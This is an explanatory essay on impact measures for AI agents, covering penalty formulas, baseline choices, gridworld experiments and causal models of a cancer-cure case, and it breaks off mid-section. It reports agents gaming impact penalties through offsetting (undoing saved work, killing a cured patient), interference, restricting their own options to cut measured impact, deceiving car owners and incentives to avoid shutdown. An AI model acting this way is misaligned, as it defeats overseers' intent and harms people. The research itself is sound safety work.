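# Can the effects of an AI agent's action be separated when its impact is measured?

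## What is being measured when an AI agent's impact is measured?

An impact measure is a number for how much an AI agent's action changes the world. An agent is any system that picks actions to score well on some objective. Designers who use an impact measure usually subtract it from the agent's reward, which gives the agent a reason to do its task with little disturbance. Most work on impact measures concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. The approach assumes, as people often do in ordinary speech, that one can say which changes in the world are effects of a given action and which of those effects are part of the task.

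### Why penalise impact

If an agent is rewarded for crossing a room, and earlier rewards count for more than later ones, its best policy is to sprint. *Impact Regularization*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, points out that the sprint may leave a huge mess, which the agent was never told to make or avoid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that breaks vases while carrying a box across a room, and another that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. A designer could list each of these side effects as forbidden. Krakovna and colleagues think that such lists, or trial and error with the reward, can be enough in a narrow set of environments, but that they take a lot of human input and probably won't scale to more complex and diverse environments.

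*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why damage is harder to specify than the task. It splits the reward that a designer would ideally write into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. Because the designer builds the agent for the task, the considerations relevant to the task come to mind fairly easily, while the environmental part has to cover everything else that could happen. This difficulty is related to the frame problem in classical AI, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

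People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves (a point Lindner and colleagues take from earlier work by Shah and colleagues), so a large change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. Penalising large changes therefore serves as a rough substitute for the wishes that the designer left out of the reward. This approximation is weakest where the existing state is bad, as it often is in medicine, where nobody wants to preserve a patient's tumour, for example.

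The motive is stronger for very capable systems. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observe that a powerful AI could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, connect the idea to Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, which asks for an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and does nothing else. Low-impact research concerns the requirement to do nothing else. Researchers hope that "do little besides the task" is an easier objective to give a machine than the full range of human values.

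### The penalty formula

Most proposals have the same shape. In the notation of Lindner and colleagues, slightly simplified, the agent receives at each time step *t*

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at that step, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified, including any environmental considerations the designer remembered. The baseline $b_t$ is the state that $s_t$ is compared with. It might be the agent's starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure *d* turns the difference between the two states into a number, for instance by counting changed variables or by checking which future states have become harder to reach. The weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how many points of reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

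Krakovna and colleagues compare two agents. One has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. The other has to make an omelette. Both would by default do something irreversible, but only the second has to. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard rule against irreversible changes, because the rule would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. The penalty's weight should be high enough to outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase, but not the large gain from breaking the eggs.

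In an invented example, the shortcut is worth 1 point and the omelette 100, while the broken vase counts as 5 units of deviation and the broken eggs as 10. Any λ between 0.2 and 10 then leads the agent to spare the vase and make the omelette. If the agent is in a great hurry and the shortcut is worth 60 points, protecting the vase requires a λ above 12, but any λ above 10 prevents the omelette, so no single setting is right for both. The formula doesn't distinguish the eggs, which are part of the task, from the vase, which is broken by accident. It gave the right behaviour in the first case only because of the relative sizes of the rewards and deviations.

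Armstrong and Levinstein address one version of this problem by capping the task reward but not the impact penalty. The agent can get close to the cap fairly easily, and too little reward then remains to offset the penalty for a large impact. This limits the worst trade-offs, but it doesn't identify which of the agent's modest effects are wanted.

The formula leaves prediction implicit. An agent choosing its next action has to predict the effects, because they haven't happened yet. Naiff and Goel therefore list three things an agent needs to judge an action's impact: a default world, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do. The agent bases its decision on the predicted impact, which can be much lower than the actual impact if its model is poor.

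### From reduced impact to side effects

The early proposals addressed a larger danger than broken vases. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) started from the idea that if a superintelligent AI is loose in the world, its goals are the most important fact anyone could know about the future. If an AI has reduced impact, by contrast, a world without it should look much like the world with it. To make "a world without it" precise, Armstrong imagined a master AI whose only action is to write the source code of a second AI. The code is sent along a wire, where a chance event has a small probability of erasing it. He then compared the futures in which the code gets through with those in which it doesn't.

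The two sets of futures can't match exactly, since one contains a working AI and the other doesn't. Armstrong proposed grouping similar worlds by a very long list of measurements, such as the GDP of every country and the ticket prices of travelling circuses, and checking whether each group is about equally likely with or without a working AI. He conceded that an AI might take over the cosmos without changing any of these measurements. He hoped that, with enough varied measurements, an AI that wanted only a thousand paperclips would not find a takeover worth the risk.

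In an early reply to the post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the formula, arguing that a huge penalty defined over the whole world would lead an agent to exert a great deal of power, because holding the world to its expected course takes power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that the agent can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 point and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the agent will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designer therefore needs a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for drastic plans but leaves some useful plans with a positive score. This reasoning is sound, but the difficulty then lies in choosing such a penalty, and Christiano himself doubted that a generally useful notion of reduced impact was possible.

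Armstrong and Levinstein turned the post into a framework. They write the agent's utility as the task goal minus μ times a penalty. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on, again because a chance event blocked a signal (here, a patch of unstable gas in the signal's path). Their variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Let *X* stand for the AI turning on and *V* for one complete set of values of the variables. One of their penalties is the largest gap, over all such sets, between the probability of *V* given *X* and given not-*X*. Another measures how much knowing that the AI turned on would change the expected value of the future, as judged by a large collection of different utility functions. A third treats impact as detectability, on the reasoning that a nineteenth-century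 Londoner who left no trace in any record probably had very little impact.

None of these quantities measures harm. The post *low impact versus low side effects* gives the example of a small change in the weather on Venus. People would happily accept this change in exchange for a cure for cancer, and so should an AI trained to avoid bad side effects. In a low-impact AI, however, the same change would be alarming, because only an immensely powerful system could affect something so massive and far away. Impact in this sense is evidence of power, and its size need not match how much people mind the change.

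The emphasis shifted in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, treated negative side effects as one of several practical problems and discussed penalties on impact as a remedy. Later proposals, including that of Krakovna and colleagues, could be run in small simulated worlds with agents that learn. The aim was now to stop a robot from breaking things unnecessarily, which requires a measure closer to what people care about. Researchers still pursue both this aim and the earlier one under the same name, and a measure that suits one may suit the other badly.

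### Effects in a causal model

Talk of effects becomes exact in a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how its direct causes determine it. Three variables are enough for a start. Let *T* be 1 if an agent gives a patient a cancer drug and 0 if it doesn't, let *C* be 1 if the tumour is destroyed, and let *D* be 1 if a certain death occurs. Drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, the model is

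T → C → D, with a further arrow T → D.

The drug may affect the patient's death through the tumour, directly, or in both ways. The equations specify which, and they may also include terms for background conditions, such as the state of the patient's kidneys.

A counterfactual is what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. We compute it by holding the background conditions at their actual values, replacing the equation for *T* with the other choice, and solving the remaining equations again. The total effect of the drug on the death is the value of *D* when *T* is set to 1 minus its value when *T* is set to 0, which includes the effects through every causal route. When chance plays a part, we compare probabilities instead.

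Setting a variable differs from observing it. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the treated will die more often than the untreated even when the drug helps, because the illness influences both the treatment and the death. Armstrong's chance event on the wire physically prevents this confusion. Nothing influences both the noise and later events, so any difference between the two sets of futures must come from whether the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity, but note that a causal or counterfactual comparison might be preferable for someone interested in the consequences of switching the AI on.

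In these terms, an impact measure with a do-nothing baseline summarizes total effects. It finds the difference that the action makes to each variable in the model and combines the differences into one number. (A measure that uses the starting state as its baseline compares before and after, and involves no counterfactual.) Naiff and Goel add that an agent reasons counterfactually about something it has already done, but causally about options that are still open.

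### A cure and a death

Armstrong and Levinstein mention that the goal "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Discussions of impact measures also include a subtler case, a cure that kills the patient at the moment when the cancer would have killed her. Neither example specifies how the cure and the death are connected, though a good deal depends on it. The three cases below, invented for illustration, connect them in different ways. In each, an agent gives the drug, the tumour disappears and somebody dies.

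- **Version (a).** The drug clears the tumour and separately poisons the heart. Doxorubicin, a long-established chemotherapy drug, can damage heart muscle in this way, though usually more slowly than the example needs.
- **Version (b).** The drug does nothing to the heart directly. It destroys the tumour so fast that the dying cells spill potassium, phosphate and nucleic acids into the blood. The body turns the nucleic acids into uric acid, the kidneys may fail, and the excess potassium can stop the heart. Doctors call this tumour lysis syndrome. The danger is greatest with large, fast-growing blood cancers that respond well to treatment, and doctors try to prevent it with fluids and with drugs that lower uric acid.
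- **Version (c).** The patient recovers completely. Two years later she is driving home and kills a pedestrian.

We assume that the patient would have lived for about another year without the drug. In versions (a) and (b), *D* is her death within a week of the treatment. In version (c), it is the pedestrian's death. The last column of the table covers the case where somebody gives the drug but somehow keeps the tumour intact.

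| Version | Equation for the death | *D* with the drug | *D* without the drug | *D* with the drug, tumour kept intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) poisoned heart | D = T | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (b) tumour lysis | D = C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) pedestrian | D = C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In all three versions, the total effects are that the tumour goes and one death occurs that otherwise would not have. A deviation measure that uses only *C* and *D*, and compares only the outcomes with and without the drug, must therefore give all three the same penalty. The last column distinguishes (a) from (b), but it describes a situation that occurs in neither the actual world nor the baseline. Versions (b) and (c) match even in that column, so distinguishing them requires more variables, such as the potassium in the blood, the patient's decision to drive and the pedestrian's step off the kerb.

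An agent often doesn't need to tell an action's effects apart. Suppose a second drug clears the tumour just as well without harming the heart. If the deviation measure simply adds up changes, the tumour's disappearance counts equally against both drugs, and only the patient's death makes their scores differ. The agent therefore picks the safer drug without anyone having sorted the effects. The same is true of the vase, since the agent can go around it.

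The convenience ends when no harmless alternative exists and the agent has to decide whether to act at all. It can also end when someone dies in the baseline. Without treatment, the patient dies within about a year. If the measure compares the resulting world with the baseline after that year and records only whether she is alive, the drug that kills her leaves the world closer to the baseline than the drug that saves her. An agent whose specified reward depends only on the tumour would then prefer the drug that kills her.

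To avoid that result, or to judge the three versions differently, a designer has to draw distinctions that the total effect leaves out. One is between the agent's contribution and that of other causes, which in version (c) include a driver and a pedestrian acting on their own plans. Another is between side effects and task effects, which are the consequences that the people who set the task wanted or accept as part of its success. The destroyed tumour is clearly a task effect, but it is less clear whether the patient's next forty years are one too. A designer could also separate causal routes in version (a), because the drug reaches the heart by a path that bypasses the tumour. This separation is harder to make in version (b), where the harm comes through the cure itself. Finally, a designer may want to count only the effects that the agent could foresee. Tumour lysis is a well-known risk.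 Nobody could have predicted this particular pedestrian's death, although anyone who cures enough patients can predict that some of them will eventually cause a fatal road accident.

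## Does comparing the world with and without the action isolate its effects?

"The world without the action" is clear enough for a single decision, such as whether to give the cancer patient her drug. The phrase can mean several things when an agent works for hours or years, because the agent makes thousands of decisions in a world that also changes by itself. Researchers mostly use three baselines. In what follows, $s_0$ is the state in which the agent starts, $s_t$ is the actual state at step *t*, and $N(s)$ is the state that follows *s* if the agent does nothing for one step. Doing nothing for *t* steps from *s* gives $N^t(s)$.

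- **Starting state:** $b_t = s_0$, the world as the agent found it.
- **Inaction since the start:** $b_t = N^t(s_0)$, the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction:** $b_t = N(s_{t-1})$, the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

When the outcome depends on chance, $N(s)$ is a probability distribution over states. Doing nothing is one of the agent's available actions, usually called a no-op. Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

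Comparing the world with one where the agent has done nothing since the start gives the total effect of its actions so far. Comparing it with stepwise inaction, where the agent skips only its last action, gives the effect of that action alone and treats earlier actions as part of the background. Comparing it with the starting state isolates the agent's effect only if nothing else in the world changes.

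### Interference

In a hospital, patients recover, go home or die, and the starting-state baseline penalises an agent for all these changes, even those it didn't cause. The agent can lower its penalty by preventing the changes, which researchers call interference.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats the sushi. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent trying to keep the starting state reachable has a reason to knock it off the belt before the person can eat it. Either inaction baseline removes that reason,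 because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave an exact definition of an incentive to interfere. It considers an agent that earns no task reward, only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. This agent has no legitimate reason to depart from the default course of events, so if another course of action scores higher than the default, there is an incentive to interfere. The paper proves that its own method, which uses inaction since the start as its baseline, creates no such incentive in a world without chance.

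Chance complicates the comparison. In an example from the same paper, a person walks into the agent's room and has a 10% probability of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone if they are going to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself if they aren't. An average over all the possibilities contains a tenth of a broken vase, which matches neither case. The better comparison keeps chance events the same in both worlds, so that a person who stumbles in the actual world also stumbles in the baseline. Structural causal models do this by holding the background conditions at their actual values. In a simulator, a programmer can do it by reusing the random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

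### Offsetting

Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent has done nothing since the start goes wrong when the agent improves on what would have happened. In a second gridworld from the 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designer wants it to do that and then stay put.

The following timetable is invented, except for the reward of 50 and the episode length of 20 steps. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 4. Instead, the agent lifts the vase off the belt at step 1 and collects the 50 points. It can then leave the vase on the floor or put it back on the belt at step 3. If the agent puts it back, the vase has missed two moves of the belt and breaks at step 6. The deviation is 1 at each step where the vase is intact in one of the two states being compared and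 broken in the other, and the weight λ is 1.

| Baseline | Agent leaves the vase off the belt | Agent puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Inaction since the start | 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 0 = 50 |

If the baseline is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start, the vase is broken there from step 4 to step 20. An agent that keeps the vase safe is penalized for all 17 of those steps. If it puts the vase back, it is penalized only for steps 4 and 5, because after that the vase is broken in both worlds. The agent therefore takes the reward for saving the vase and then destroys it, which researchers call offsetting.

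Changing the weight λ wouldn't save the vase. The agent scores 50 − 2λ if it puts the vase back on the belt and 50 − 17λ if it doesn't, so putting it back scores higher for every λ above zero. Once λ exceeds 25, both scores are negative, and the agent leaves the vase on the belt from the start.

The cured patient raises the same problem as the vase. In the baseline she dies after about a year, so an agent that has already collected its reward for destroying the tumour could reduce its penalty by killing her. Naiff and Goel add that the danger grows with time, because people make decisions that depend on a large change, and undoing it long afterward may do severe harm.

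### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues ran agents in both environments with every combination of the three baselines and several deviation measures. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score on a performance measure hidden from the agent. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

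In the sushi test, both inaction baselines scored close to 1 under every deviation measure. When the starting state was the baseline, two of the three families of measures scored 0 because the agent removed the sushi. Those two track how many states or goals the agent can still reach. The third measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Under it the agent didn't interfere, but only because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and couldn't influence any choice.

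In the vase test, the starting-state and stepwise-inaction baselines worked under every measure. The baseline of inaction since the start produced offsetting in five of the eight variants tested. A sixth gave a mixed result, which the researchers attributed to the learning process not having settled. The two variants that worked penalise only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset.

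These two environments can show whether a penalty does harm but not whether it helps, because an agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. A third environment, where a box can get stuck in a corner, does test for benefit. The result there depended on the deviation measure and not on the baseline. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and no agent in a hospital has such a model.

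Krakovna and colleagues relaxed that last condition in their 2020 experiments by letting agents estimate the outcome of doing nothing from their own experience. They report results similar to those with an exact model. In one comparison, a neural network estimated how well the agent could still perform possible future tasks, and the agent earned extra reward for preserving that ability. The agent interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline, and 0.05 times when the baseline was inaction since the start. The environment is still tiny, but the baseline reduced interference without requiring perfect foresight.

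### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Stepwise inaction, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, passed both tests. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and can't cancel the penalty by undoing the change later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Victoria Krakovna under her username, describes stepwise inaction as the baseline then generally considered best and explains what is wrong with it.

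The invented timetable already shows one fault in the simple form of the stepwise baseline. It gave the two plans the same score, so the agent had no reason to put the vase back, but also no reason to leave it safe. The vase would have broken at step 6 even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is not penalized. The same happens when an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step after the agent lets go, the vase is in the air and still intact. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall and the broken vase.

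The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent simulates what would follow from the current state and from the baseline state if it did nothing from then on, and compares the two futures. The vase hits the ground only in the rollout from the current state, because in the baseline the agent never let go of it. The agent is therefore penalized for the breakage when it drops the vase.

Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues take the whole future into account and give less weight to later steps. For the simplest of their deviation measures this amounts to

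$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, d\big(N^k(s_t),\, N^k(b_t)\big)$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and that γ is 0.9. If the vase breaks three steps into the rollout, the agent pays 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it takes fifty steps to break, the agent pays about 0.005. Rollouts capture delayed effects in principle, but with heavy discounting a slow harm costs almost nothing. A γ closer to 1 reduces this problem, though the agent then has to predict further ahead.

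Rollouts also break the tie in the timetable. If they compare only the vase's final condition, the agent loses 1 point for lifting the vase off and another for putting it back. The agent leaves the vase on the floor because that scores 49, while putting it back scores 48.

### Where rollouts still fail

Suppose an agent's task is to go to the shop, and it has to open the front door to get out. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. In this example, which Krakovna and colleagues work out formally, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty for it when it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open and goes to the shop.

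In Vika's higher-stakes version, an agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps rolling unless the agent intervenes. The road has a red light further along, with a pedestrian crossing. When the agent accelerates, the rollout includes the collision, so the agent is penalized for it. After that, running the light is the default. Braking doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, and would probably add another because it deviates from the default. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the car in the baseline is still at A and the pedestrian is alive, so braking lowers the penalty.

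A little algebra shows why the stepwise method fails here. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the vase ends up broken when the agent carries out the first *k* actions of its plan and then does nothing, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of action *k*, as the rollouts measure it, is $y_k - y_{k-1}$. Added up over *n* actions, these effects give

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (y_k - y_{k-1}) = y_n - y_0$$

which is exactly the total effect of the whole plan. Opening the door contributes +1, closing it contributes −1, and the sum is 0, as it should be. A penalty, however, doesn't keep the minus sign. If it counts only losses, opening and closing the door costs 1 + 0, the same as leaving it open. If it counts every change, it costs 1 + 1, and the careful agent pays twice as much as the careless one. The stepwise comparison measures the effect of each action correctly, but the penalties no longer add up to the effect of the plan.

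Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that, at each step, penalizes the agent for any increase in deviation since the previous step and rewards it equally for any decrease. Over a whole episode, these penalties and rewards cancel, except for a term that depends on how far the final state is from its baseline. If that baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent closes the door again, but it also puts the vase back on the belt, because both actions are rewarded.

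Version (b) of the cancer case works like the red light. Suppose the agent has to give the drug first, and can then prevent the kidney failure with fluids. In the rollout after the drug, the patient dies because nobody gives the fluids. The agent is penalized for a death that it could still prevent, and then has no further reason to prevent it. Lindner and colleagues give a related example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent takes off but can't prepare its landing, so the jump looks worse than it is. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of inaction. This would help in the patient's case, as long as the policy includes giving the fluids.

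### Krakovna's tradeoff and her repair

Vika concludes that the stepwise baseline has to trade off preventing offsetting against giving the agent an incentive to stop a harm already under way. It prevents offsetting by ignoring what the agent did earlier, which also removes the incentive to stop such a harm. Some offsetting is good, such as closing the door or braking at the light, both of which undo the agent's own earlier actions. Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect is part of the task, as the saved vase is and the open door isn't. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either of them.

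To fix this, she proposes going back to comparing with a world where the agent has done nothing since the start, accepting offsetting in general, and using the task reward to protect the task's effects. The agent would earn a reward at every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward when the vase leaves the belt. She argues that specifying which effects belong to the task is part of specifying what the agent should do, and that it is reasonable to expect the reward to cover this.

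In the invented timetable, suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step the vase is intact. An agent that keeps the vase off the belt scores 20 − 17λ, and one that puts it back scores 5 − 2λ. Keeping it off is better as long as λ is below 1, so the repair works if the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step. An agent still benefits from closing the door, because the task gives no reward for an open door.

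Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it accept other damage in the same states. Many tasks have no state that marks their completion and give reward gradually. An agent that earns reward for as long as the vase stands has a new reason to resist being switched off. They also doubt the assumption behind the repair, arguing that in all but simple tasks nobody can assign a reward to every consequence of the task, and that the ones left out count as zero.

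The last point is the most damaging, in my reading of the cancer case it would be decisive, 

because a designer can easily reward an absent tumour but would also have to reward each later year of the patient's life, along with whatever she does in it. The objection about shutdown is easier to meet if the task has a fixed end. How to recognise a task effect in the first place is a separate problem, and the repair presupposes an answer to it.

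For tasks with occasional rewards, Vika also suggests a hybrid that uses inaction since the start as the baseline, but restarts it from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has earned its reward for lifting the vase, the new baseline contains a vase on the floor, so putting it back would incur a penalty. The driver, who earns nothing before B, still has a reason to brake. To catch harms already under way, the agent needs a rollout at each restart. But if it earns its reward when the tumour disappears and the kidneys can only be saved afterwards, the patient's death is part of the new baseline and the red-light problem returns.

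The stepwise baseline is also popular because an agent can compute it from the previous state alone, which suits standard learning algorithms. To compute the baseline of inaction since the start, the agent also has to know how much time has passed.

### Inconsistency over time

Stuart Armstrong raised a different complaint in July 2020, in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and its penalty depends on how much each move changes the time it would need to reach a red button, which earns it no reward. The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves and passes within three squares of the red one, while a detour of 46 moves stays at least seven squares away.

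If the robot also has a free action that stops it from moving south for a while, taking that action incurs one penalty, because the red button becomes harder to reach. After that, the robot's position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red button, so it walks straight to the blue button without further penalty. The robot has restricted an option it would never have used, only because the penalty depends on that option.

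Stuart Armstrong first presented this problem as a fault of the stepwise baseline, but he extended it to the other two baselines in the same post. Two days later, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), he traced it to deviation measures that depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions. If a penalty depends only on states of the world, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent gains nothing by restricting its later choices. He adds that the problem reappears if "unable to go south" is redescribed as a state of the world. The problem therefore gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another, but it does show that an agent may be able to alter the comparison itself, and so reduce its measured impact without reducing its actual impact.

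### When doing nothing does harm

Both inaction baselines rely on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, or at least neutral. This fails for a self-driving car in a bend, which leaves the road if the agent stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road the stepwise baseline contains a crash at almost every moment. An agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash as well. If the deviation measure counts every change, the agent receives a penalty for each crash it avoids. The baseline of inaction since the start can have the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving, an example Lindner and colleagues mention.

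The world without the action can also mean different things. Suppose an agent controls a patient's infusion pump. If the agent sends no new command, the pump may continue at the last rate. If somebody switches the system off, the pump may stop. If the hospital had never installed the agent, a nurse would be adjusting the pump by hand. The same command has a different effect relative to each of these alternatives, and no causal model can determine which comparison the designer meant.

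In the comments on Vika's post, a reader asked whether the baseline should include a judgement of whether the default is good. She answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. If the agent is never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. This is a good defence of a baseline without the agent, but a weaker one of the stepwise baseline on a winding road, because the agent drove the car into the bend.

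A designer could compare the agent's action with a policy known to be safe, such as following the road, instead of with inaction. Lindner and colleagues note that writing such a policy takes time and expert knowledge and isn't always feasible, and a policy for roads wouldn't work for infusion pumps. Turner suggested in the same comments that one could train a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens, and measure the agent against that. He also considered comparing each possible next state with the present one, but found that this gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because the agent is currently running and being switched off counts as a very large change.

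Recent work has not settled on one baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, use stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalise the same action several times and gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing. They argue for this choice but don't test it against other baselines. In their gridworlds, an agent walks to a goal past large vats, which it can smash, and in some versions a person is trapped in one. In the basic version with a trapped person, an agent trained with only the side-effect penalty rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes. Doing nothing also leaves the person in the vat, so the agent received no penalty for walking past but was penalised for smashing the vat. When Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for improving the other person's situation, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

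*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids the no-op. Its model has a separate set of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent, so the nurse could still be at the pump. The baseline is the value that people could expect from that world, according to their true preferences, and the paper calls an agent's performance detrimental if it falls below this. Saving a vase or curing a patient then raises the agent's score above the baseline, and the agent has nothing to gain from undoing its work. But the paper uses the baseline as a threshold for analysing outcomes, not as a penalty for training agents. Computing it would require a full account of human preferences, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

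## Which consequences belong to the task and which are side effects?

In the example of the vase on the conveyor belt, it is easy to tell which effects belong to the task. It is harder with a cure for cancer, because its consequences go on for decades and whoever orders the cure will have thought of very few of them.

### Yudkowsky's dilemma

Yudkowsky considered an AI that has to cure cancer while changing everything else as little as possible. A cure lowers the number of deaths. If the AI tracks the global death rate and is penalised for every departure from a world without the cure, it can reduce its penalty by killing about as many people as it saves, which is a form of offsetting. He also imagined an AI that has to paint all cars pink. The owners will notice, talk about it and perhaps post pictures online, which changes many memories and computers in ways that are hard to reverse. The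 AI could avoid those changes by tricking the owners into not noticing the new colour.

An impact measure that exempts everything that follows from the task's success would also exempt serious harm. If the pink paint consists of nanomachines, microscopic devices that build copies of themselves, they might turn the car pink, keep copying themselves and consume some bystanders. Their spread follows from the painted car just as the owner's surprise does, so both would be exempt. The exemption also gives up part of Armstrong and Levinstein's aim, which was low impact even for an AI with a dangerous goal, because the consequences of achieving such a goal are the ones a designer most needs to count.

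The obvious difference between the two consequences is that people object to the nanomachines but not to the surprise. Yudkowsky points out that a measure that relies on this difference already contains the human values it was supposed to do without. He looked for a criterion that would separate them without relying on what people like, and he left open whether one exists.

Vaniver, a participant in a later forum discussion, doubted that the split helps, because dividing a problem in two is useful only if the halves can be solved independently. An agent that minimises side effects will minimise the good ones too, and Vaniver thought it hard to specify how a side effect differs from an effect that is just causally downstream. Telling an AI to pursue a goal while keeping a penalty low works only if the designer has specified both correctly. The causal graph of the cancer case supports the objection.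 One arrow leads from the destroyed tumour to the patient's kidney failure in version (b), and another could lead from the destroyed tumour to her eightieth birthday, but the graph doesn't show which of these effects is part of the task.

Krakovna has described a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. This definition classifies the omelette and vase cases correctly. Alexander Turner objected that most of the difficulty then lies in defining "necessary", and the cancer case supports his objection. If the objective is only that the tumour is gone, the patient's survival is unnecessary, because the agent could destroy the tumour and then kill her. Her survival therefore counts as a side effect, and the agent again has a reason to prevent it. The definition gives the right answer if the objective is that the patient is alive and well at eighty, but only because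 the designer has included the wanted consequence in the objective.

### Counting the ways to do the task

Yudkowsky tentatively suggested looking at all the ways an agent could complete the task. A measure could exempt the effects that most of them produce and penalise the rest. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, while only a few release something that spreads. This measure would not require information about what anybody wants.

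The problem is how to count the ways of doing the task. In the invented example below, the measure exempts any consequence that follows from more than half of them.

| What counts as one way | Owner notices | Nanomachines spread |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool: brush, roller, spray gun, nanomachines | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The same, but with 20 nanomachine designs counted separately | 23 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
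| The same, but with 100 kinds of brush counted separately too | 122 of 122 | 20 of 122 |

The first and third counts penalise the spread, while the second exempts it. All three describe the same options, and no fact about paint determines whether two designs count as one method or two. A more capable AI will also think of more exotic methods, so its count may get worse as it learns. A designer could weight each method by how likely a human painter would be to use it. That is sensible for cars, but it brings in human preferences through human behaviour, and it gives little guidance on tasks that no human has done.

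A typical consequence can also be bad. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. We would want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown released some. In version (a) of the cancer case, the rule would exempt the damage to the patient's heart if most drugs that clear her tumour also damage the heart. Version (b) is worse because its equation for the death is D = C. In that model every way of destroying the tumour kills her, so the rule exempts her death no matter how those ways are counted.

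### Listing the allowed consequences, or asking

The designer could instead list which consequences of success are allowed. Yudkowsky thought this might be manageable, because a limited AI doing ordinary tasks may have only a few good further effects to list. For a cancer cure, the designer might list that patients notice they feel better, hospitals lose income, and more people are alive and using resources. The agent would then minimise all other effects.

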